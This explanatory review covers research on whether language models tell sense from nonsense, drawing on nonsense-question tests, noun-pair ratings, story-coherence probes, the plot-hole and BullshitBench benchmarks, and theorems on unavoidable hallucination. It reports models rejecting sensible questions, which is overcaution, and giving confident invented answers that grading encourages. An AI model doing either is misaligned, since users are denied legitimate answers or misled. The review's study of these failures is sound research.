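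GPT-3 also rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions, five of which it had no way to answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is. In a separate test, Sabeti rewrote the nonsense examples from the prompt as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because of the example about jumping from Hawaii. The prompt also didn't help GPT-3 recognize physical impossibility. It answered that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. GPT-3 was right to treat these as real questions, but a model that answers yes to them would also accept a fire under water.

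Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. GPT-3 still gave the nonsense reply when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Based on only about two dozen questions, Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. If he was right about the cause, the prompt made GPT-3 behave much like a surprisal threshold, which also tends to reject whatever is rare.

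### Cake apples and licked badgers

*The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) reduced the task to two nouns. "Beach ball" and "apple cake" mean something to any English speaker, while "ball beach" and "cake apple" do not, even though both orders are grammatical. The phrases came from *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012), in which 150 people rated subsets of 2,160 pairs for meaningfulness from 0 to 4. The nonsense pairs were meaningful ones reversed. Riccardi and Desai removed the pairs with middling ratings, which left 1,768.

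They gave three models the same rating task in April 2023. A model failed on a phrase if its rating had less than a 5% chance of coming from the human raters. GPT-4 failed on 23% of the phrases, Google's Bard on 43% and GPT-3.5 on 49%. In case the models had trouble with the numerical scale, Riccardi and Desai also asked for a plain verdict of "makes sense" or "nonsense". They measured how well each model separated the two kinds of phrase with a statistic from signal detection theory:

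d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of sensible phrases that the model accepts, F is the share of nonsense phrases that it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0. GPT-4 scored 1.79, GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 and Bard scored 0.55. Together with the measure of bias that Riccardi and Desai report, these scores imply the following error rates:

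| Model | Nonsense accepted | Sensible phrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7% |
| Bard | 57% | 23% |

GPT-4 accepted far less nonsense than GPT-3.5, but it rejected more than three times as many sensible phrases. GPT-4 still leads on d′, which takes both errors into account, but GPT-3.5 would rank first if only rejections of sensible phrases were counted.

One of the test's developers reported in a Sun Journal article that, in later results, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best on the plain verdicts but still scored well below people. The models' main error was finding too much meaning. People rated "cake apple" about 1 out of 4, while the models rated it between 2 and 4. The developer concedes that the low-rated phrases could make sense in some context, since a beach covered with balls could be called a "ball beach". Olsen and Padó also found that people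 see more sense in strange sentences after reading a suitable context. A model's high rating for "ball beach" may reflect what the phrase could mean, while the human raters judged whether it already means anything.

To recognize that an odd text is sensible, a language model must be able to find meanings for new phrases, but the same skill can lead it to supply a meaning that the writer never intended. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023) tested this skill on unfamiliar noun compounds, and GPT-3 interpreted 83% of them correctly, compared with 73% for people. The test included only compounds for which the researchers could think of a plausible meaning, and the paper notes that some reasonable human answers were marked wrong.

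In April 2025, users of Google's search engine found they could invent a saying, type it with the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes the trick. The most famous example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the summary gave the meaning as "you can't deceive someone a second time".

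Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defends some of these explanations. The badger one is a fair guess at what a speaker might mean, and a person who heard the sentence at a party might guess the same. The explanation is coherent, but it wrongly implies that the saying exists, which is a hallucination about the history of English.

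### Stories with one wrong sentence

Whole stories test coherence better than phrases do, because a story supplies its own context. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for research on human readers, and the team wrote the other seven with Claude's help. The two stories in a pair are almost identical. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one story and never worries about her diet in the other. In both, she later orders a cheeseburger and fries.

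De Langis and colleagues tested six post-trained open models, two of which write out reasoning before they answer. They first trained a probe to recognize the contradictory version of a story from the model's activations at the end of either the critical sentence or the whole story. Then they had each model rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt because small changes in wording and layout can change a model's answer.

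| Model | Probe, critical sentence | Probe, end of story | Rating, coherent version | Rating, contradictory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, with reasoning | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

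The probes were right at least 80% of the time at the critical sentence, yet only two of the models rated the coherent versions at least a point higher on average than the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave both versions nearly the same rating. Asking a true-or-false question about coherence did not improve the results. Reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it sometimes led a model to flag harmless details as odd. Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged a character's extra workouts before and after his walks.

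This gap resembles the one that Lepori and colleagues found between difference vectors and sentence probability. But the probe's task was easier than the judge's. De Langis and colleagues gave the probe the location of the critical sentence and trained it on labelled stories, while the judge had to search the story with no such help. The study also had no human ratings on the same scale. A reader might reasonably give 5 out of 7 to a story with one wrong sentence, in which case Llama 3.1 70B's ratings would look about right, but Qwen2.5 7B's would still look wrong.

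The probes' accuracy drops by the end of the story, which suggests one reason for the poor ratings. The model may register the conflict when it reads about the cheeseburger but retain little trace of it by the time it gives a rating. De Langis and colleagues point out that the information may instead stay with the earlier token, where attention could still retrieve it. In that case, the model has access to the information but fails to use it.

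### Broken settings and broken characters

Ten of the 25 contradictions break the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. The other 15 break a character's trait, as Mary's order does. De Langis and colleagues found that the models were more sensitive to broken settings. They suggest that a model can recognize rain in the desert as odd from general knowledge, whereas only the story establishes that Mary is a vegetarian. If they are right, a judge should be fairly good at detecting a campfire on an ordinary seabed and worse at detecting one that breaks a rule the story invented.

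The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. It comes partly from perplexity, which rose by more points in the setting stories than in the trait stories. For Llama 3.1 70B on the original 18 pairs, the contradiction raised the critical sentence's perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories and from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories. But perplexity nearly doubled in both, so average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by about the same amount. For Qwen2.5 72B, the ratio was larger in the trait stories. The probes provide better evidence, since they were generally more accurate on the setting stories, but they were tested on very few stories.

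De Langis and colleagues also report that people show no such asymmetry. Readers spent an average of 1.97 seconds on the critical sentence in setting stories and 1.91 seconds in trait stories, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the team did not test whether a contradiction slowed readers equally in both kinds of story, so this comparison is weak evidence about which contradictions people notice.

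In a 2026 version of the paper, de Langis and colleagues added stories that explain the apparent contradiction. In one, Joan has overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. Mary's cheeseburger therefore surprises Joan, but the story is coherent. Probes distinguished these stories from the contradictory ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The team suggests that the models may represent how unexpected an event is rather than whether it is coherent.

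The other results don't quite fit that account. If the probes responded only to surprise, they should have separated the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, in which a cheeseburger is unsurprising. But they were right only 43% to 54% of the time on that comparison too. Either the explanation removed some of the surprise, or probes trained on so few stories can't pick up subtle differences. In both cases, a detector based on these activations could not be relied on to avoid flagging a story that explains its oddities.

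### Searching for a plot hole

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested judges on longer stories with errors planted in them. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, consists mostly of old fairy tales, myths and legends. They made the plot holes in six steps:

1. A language model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts that the first act establishes and scores how much each one matters later. Ahuja and colleagues keep the moderately important ones, since negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one ruins the story.
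3. A model rewrites the whole story with one of these facts negated.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the later text contradicts the beginning.
5. A model looks at the altered lines and decides whether they cause a contradiction. The story survives if at least four out of five attempts say yes.
6. At least three people check each surviving story, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

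The short set has 414 stories averaging 731 words; half contain a planted error and the rest are unchanged. The long set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words, and 97 of them contain an error. A judge had to say whether each story contained an error. In a stricter test, it also had to identify at least one sentence that caused the error and one that it contradicted. For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, and each story received three responses.

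| Judge | Short, verdict | Short, verdict and place | Long, verdict | Long, verdict and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Sentence-pair classifier | 53% | 4% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
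| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| People | 76% | 68% | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories, though the students misjudged about a quarter of them. On long stories, no model beat always answering "no error" by more than two percentage points on the stricter test. The sentence-pair classifier did badly at both lengths because statements that look contradictory in isolation are often consistent in context. These models are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would do.

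More reasoning only sometimes raised scores. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stricter score on short stories from 55% to 66%. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote about five times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but its stricter score fell from 52% to 47%. Ahuja and colleagues saw reasoning models generate a wrong hypothesis and keep producing arguments for it until they reached a wrong verdict. They also point out that a long story has too many possible contradictions for a model to check one by one.

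Checking a story may not be easier than writing one, because a judge of a whole story has to find the relevant pair of lines as well as check them. Checking a pair that is already marked is the easier task, but even this produced many false alarms. People accepted only about 70% of the planted errors that had passed the model's own check in step 5.

Some model judges raised false alarms because they mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction or lost track of who was still alive. Others flagged magic in fairy tales as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a story in which a character who refused to try any suit more than once tried several different suits. People rarely made such reasoning mistakes. They mostly overlooked details, so they missed more errors than the best models but raised fewer false alarms.

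### Summaries and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best judge on stories that models had written. This judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second Claude prompt to verify each reported error. It reported an error in 31% of 200 original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. When models retold the 207 unedited short tales in a modern setting, the share with a reported error rose from 14% to 27% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to 53% for the worst, GPT-4o-mini.

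Summaries went wrong mainly by leaving out a necessary event. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku omitted that the brothers woke him, so in its summary the dragon chases the prince while asleep.

These shares include false alarms and leave out the errors that the judge missed. A rough correction is possible for the retellings. If the 207 original tales contain no errors, as the benchmark assumes, the judge's false alarm rate is 14%. Its overall accuracy on the short set was 74%, which then implies that it catches about 62% of planted errors. The true share of faulty stories is

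(reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings this gives (0.27 − 0.14) / (0.62 − 0.14), or 27%, and for GPT-4o-mini's it gives 81%.

The correction assumes that the judge makes false alarms equally often on modern retellings, which is doubtful. One of the faults that Ahuja and colleagues describe is a horse that talks to its owner in a modern city without surprising anyone, which they count as an impossible event in the new setting. But plenty of modern fantasy works this way, and a judge that already flags magic in fairy tales is likely to flag it more often in a modern setting. The rise in reported errors is probably real, given clear cases such as the sleeping dragon, but some of it may come from the judge mistaking conventions of modern fantasy for errors.

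### BullshitBench

Researchers have since returned to Lacker's experiment with harder questions. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of questions that use real professional terms in a plausible structure but make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives the example of a user who asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colors of its financial dashboards.

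According to Gostev's page for *BullshitBench v2*, the second version has 100 questions, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. He used 13 techniques to make them, such as inventing a framework that sounds real or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong. Three model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each answer. They grade it "clear pushback" if the model rejected the premise, "partial challenge" if it raised doubts but still worked with the premise, and "accepted nonsense" if it answered as if the question were valid. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, the three judges agree about 80% of the time.

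The table shows how often some of the models gave clear pushback in Arena's results from spring 2026.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Until the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's models then improved quickly, from 43% clear pushback for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored only 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning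 training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use extra reasoning to work out an answer rather than to question the problem. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. The differences between companies fit this conclusion, but no company has shown which part of its training is responsible.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, which analyzes 8,000 responses, argues that the benchmark's scores mix the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage with it. The distinction matters for the result that Gostev added in May 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which gave 34 answers with clear pushback, 39 with a partial challenge and 27 that accepted the nonsense. The model scores 34% for clear pushback, but it raised at least some doubt about 73% of the questions.

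Gostev also included no sensible questions, so a model that called every question nonsense would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be very good at telling sense from nonsense, or it may also reject unusual questions that deserve an answer, as GPT-3 did with the Dutch paintings. Pairing each question with a sensible one that uses similar terms and sounds equally strange would show which is true. Some of the existing questions could serve as the sensible ones with little change. The one about invoices, for example, has an intelligible answer, which is that fonts explain practically none of the variation.

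Newer judges still reject sensible text, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did with a quarter of the consistent pairs that Wan and Chen gave it in September 2026. Whether rejecting sensible text does more harm than accepting nonsense depends on how the verdict is used. The article in the Sun Journal describes a hypothetical AI agent that answers emails and receives one meant for somebody else. If the agent invents an interpretation and acts on it, nobody may notice until the damage is done, so it should reject doubtful messages readily. A program that deletes every story its judge labels incoherent should be much more reluctant to reject, because it would otherwise delete fairy tales. An editor who uses a judge to find passages to recheck can tolerate many false alarms, provided the judge quotes the two sentences it flags as contradictory. Checking them takes a few seconds, while finding a contradiction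 that the judge missed could mean rereading the whole book.

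## What statistical theory says about unavoidable errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that connects two different tasks, writing text that makes sense and judging whether text makes sense. Under the theorem, a base model produces invalid text at least about twice as often as it fails to tell valid text from invalid. The theorem concerns plausible falsehoods, so applying it to fires under water takes some care.

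### Sorting valid texts from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). They assume ideal training data, in which every text is valid. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors.

They then define a task called Is-It-Valid. Half the time, a program draws a text from the same source as the training data, and half the time it picks one of the errors at random. The task is to say which kind of text it is. Any language model can do this with its own probabilities, by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/E and rejecting it otherwise. The theorem states that

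error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Training on next-token prediction should make δ small. If δ were large, simply rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss.

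The proof splits the texts at the threshold:

1. The classifier makes a mistake when it accepts an error above the threshold or rejects a valid text below it.
2. Each error comes up in the task with probability 1/(2E), but the model writes any error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/E. It therefore writes these errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies them.
3. Half the task consists of real text, so twice the rate of wrongly rejected valid texts equals the share of real text below the threshold.
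4. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from that share by at most δ.
5. At most V/E of this output can be valid, because there are only V valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest consists of errors.
6. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

Suppose a village has 1,000 inhabitants and each training text states the birthday of one of them, with each inhabitant being equally likely to appear. The model has seen 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Of the possible texts, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors.

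| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/364,000 | 0.0002747% |
| Probability of each date for an unseen person | 1/1,000 × 1/365 | 0.0002740% |
| Misclassification rate | ½ × 200/1,000 | 10% |
| V/E | 1,000/364,000 | 0.27% |
| Miscalibration, δ | 80% − 80% | 0% |
| Lower limit on the error rate | 2 × 10% − 0.27% − 0% | 19.73% |
| Actual error rate | 20% × 364/365 | 19.95% |

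Every date for an unseen person falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the true birthdays of all 200 unseen people. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the error rate that is only slightly below the actual rate.

The model could avoid all these errors by writing only the 800 birthdays it has learned. All its output would be above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and the lower limit would fall below zero. But this model would give zero probability to 200 texts that people write, so its loss would be infinite. A base model makes such errors because it is trained to imitate the whole range of what people write, including facts it has not learned.

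### What makes the task hard

Birthdays are hard for language models because they follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala studied such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The result implies that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

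A model can memorize facts that appear only once in its training data, so its errors need not fall on those facts. But the number of such facts indicates how many others are missing from the data. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings and 20 were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

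The key step in the proof, given in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), is to imagine that the unseen birthdays are chosen only after training ends. This changes nothing, because the training text contained no information about them. By then the model's classifications of all the dates are fixed, so on this part of the task they will be wrong half the time on average. Twice one half is 1, so the error rate is about equal to the share of facts the model has not seen.

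The full rule has correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays). If s is 20% and δ is zero, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of 18.9%, but a million guarantee only 7.7%. The simple version of the rule is therefore good for large collections and too strong for small ones.

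A model can also fail because it is too simple to represent a real pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between *her mind* and *his mind*. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

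Current models are far stronger than that but can have similar weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Models process this word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its written reasoning, correctly counted one. A reader can catch this error without looking anything up, as with GPT-2's claim that Montana lies on its own western border.

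Errors in the training data are another cause. The theorem assumes there are none, but Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data, such as misconceptions and conspiracy theories, to raise the error rate above the limit.

Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can easily learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that spelling mistakes and unmatched parentheses disappear as models grow, while errors about rare, arbitrary facts remain.

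References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Most publications are mentioned many times, so few should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models represent this information poorly. That may be right, but the theory could not have predicted it, because it gives no way to tell in advance which facts a network will represent poorly.

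### What this implies for a fire under water

Kalai and colleagues don't discuss underwater fires, so applying their theorem to this error is an inference. "Fire needs oxygen and goes out in water" is a regularity, like a spelling rule, and many texts about hoses, buckets and rain depend on it. A capable model can therefore learn to tell possible fires from impossible ones, with a misclassification rate close to zero. The theorem's lower limit on how often the model writes about impossible fires can then also be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala similarly found no statistical reason for a base model to get systematic facts wrong.

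The exact date a little-known ship burned is an arbitrary fact, so a base model could keep inventing dates for such fires long after it had stopped describing them as burning on the seabed.

However, a lower limit near zero does not mean the error rate is near zero. Michaelov and colleagues found that base models had a preference for impossible words that fit the topic. The theory attributes this preference to a poor model rather than a missing fact, even if the model's activations distinguish possible from impossible events, because the classifier in the theorem uses only the model's probabilities.

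The limit is also weak for fiction, because a story can continue in very many acceptable ways. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E, the ratio of valid to invalid answers, is tiny. If a story had half as many valid continuations as invalid ones, V/E would be 50%, and the theorem would guarantee errors only if the model misclassified more than a quarter of the texts.

Kalai and colleagues left nonsense out of their main analysis, remarking without giving figures that state-of-the-art models rarely produce it. They note that the theorem still holds if nonsensical texts count as errors in the model's output but never appear in the sorting task. The lower limit then applies to hallucinations and nonsense together. A model can reach that limit with wrong birthdays alone, so the theorem does not imply that a model must write nonsense.

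### Claims that every model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that no computable language model can avoid hallucination. The proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It begins with a list of every model and a list of every possible prompt. This table shows the start of such a list, with invented answers:

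| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

The proof defines the correct answer to each prompt as the opposite of the bold answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is then wrong about prompt 0, model 1 about prompt 1, and so on. If the proof matches each model with infinitely many prompts instead of one, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

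The argument defines this truth only to contradict the models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it presumes a truth defined outside the set of models. If a program can apply a rule, then at least one program, the one that applies it, never breaks it. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect every model to break the rule about fire and water.

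Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Under diagonalization, even this model errs by definition. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) defines the correct answers to the chosen prompt as all answers except the model's most probable one. If that answer is "I don't know", it is the only wrong answer.

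*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem that every model errs on infinitely many prompts, but argues that these prompts can have a negligible total probability. For example, there are infinitely many prompts longer than a billion words, but nobody will type one. If this is right, the theorem doesn't explain the errors that users see, which come from the training data or the method of training.

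### Extensions from 2026

Kalai and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, doing so is not enough, because any model that assigns some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly assign some to false ones. If there are a thousand unseen statements for every fact, their result implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability a model assigns to new statements goes to false ones.

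No useful chatbot makes errors that often, although most of the sentences it writes are new. The figure is so high because of the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model that had seen neither "The campfire burned on the beach" nor "The campfire burned on the seabed" would have no basis for rating the first as more likely. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes everything a model could learn about fire. Das and Srivastava note that the framework has no semantic notion of truth, and that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without preventing the model from producing new statements.

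They also tested the idea on 2,350 customer reviews, using models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. Human and model judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the share that did not appear in the training data. The experiment tests for nonsense more than for factual error, but such simple models learn few of the regularities that a modern network learns.

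*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an algorithm that sees more and more examples from an unknown language (a set of strings) and must produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed if it must eventually stop making errors, but one can succeed if it may keep making them forever, even if the share of errors falls to zero. The paper also relates the permitted error rate to breadth, or how much of the language an algorithm covers. Similarly, a model that wrote only the safest stories could avoid impossible events but would miss most of the stories worth telling.

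### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training does not have to preserve calibration, and Vempala says in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the theorem, that it could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. But losing calibration is not enough to achieve this. The post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested gave far more wrong answers with near certainty than their base versions did.

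Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, whereas answering "I don't know" always earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

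They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and one of 75% means a penalty of 3.

OpenAI's summary gives the results of two older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

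| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The usual grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With either penalty, a model that never answered would outscore both. However, the models might have answered less often if their instructions had mentioned these penalties.

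For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty in the question changes which methods score best. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced errors.

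The experiment shows that grading can favor the wrong method, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

The incentive to guess explains wrong birthdays better than it explains nonsense. A model writing a story can't answer "I don't know" instead, and it gains no points by putting a fire on the seabed. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, even penalizes nonsense more than hallucination. A language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, and its instructions reserve 1 and 2 for replies that make no sense. Unhelpful replies, which probably include "I don't know", get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Training a model to score well under these rules would push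 it away from nonsense and towards confident, coherent mistakes.

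## What larger models and further training have changed

OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-2 wrote about fires under water, so there is no baseline for measuring later models. The evidence since 2019 comes from developers' lists of weaknesses, failures that critics published and others retested, and a few controlled experiments. Model size, training text and post-training mostly changed together, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them.

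### GPT-3's remaining faults

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Its developers' paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported that its samples still sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves, included paragraphs that did not follow from what came before, and began to lose coherence over long passages. The developers also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

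This was odd, because GPT-3 did well on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Its score may have been inflated because its training text included some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used. The developers flagged 29% of the questions as possible overlaps, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the rest than on the full set. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier. They couldn't prove this and marked the score with an asterisk. Even if memorization caused the drop, three points would not explain the trouble with cheese. PIQA offers two answers to choose from, and a model may recognize a sensible answer that it would not have written.

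*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) showed how easily GPT-3 lost track of a simple situation. GPT-3 wrote stories in the style of bAbI, a set of artificial texts in which people walk between rooms and pick things up. A small program recorded where everybody was and rejected any sentence that conflicted with this record. After each rejection, GPT-3 tried again. The program rejected 53.1% of the sentences, and all 50 stories needed at least one replacement. The percentage includes repeated attempts at the same sentence, so it is not the share of faulty sentences in an ordinary GPT-3 story.

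GPT-3's developers did not expect size alone to fix these faults. They pointed out that their training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance, and that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. They suggested learning the objective from people, adding reinforcement learning, or training on images as well.

### The argument about scale

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 generated a plan to cut the door in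 half with a table saw and remove the top half.

Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died because, in text, phrases about drinking something one can't smell often come before a death. They believed GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world, and that more data would make such a model more fluent but not reliable.

When the juice question was written as a multiple-choice exercise about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", so an optimist could argue that it had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. Later work by Lepori and colleagues on models' activations gives some support to both sides, since a model can represent the difference between possible and impossible events and still give an impossible word a high probability.

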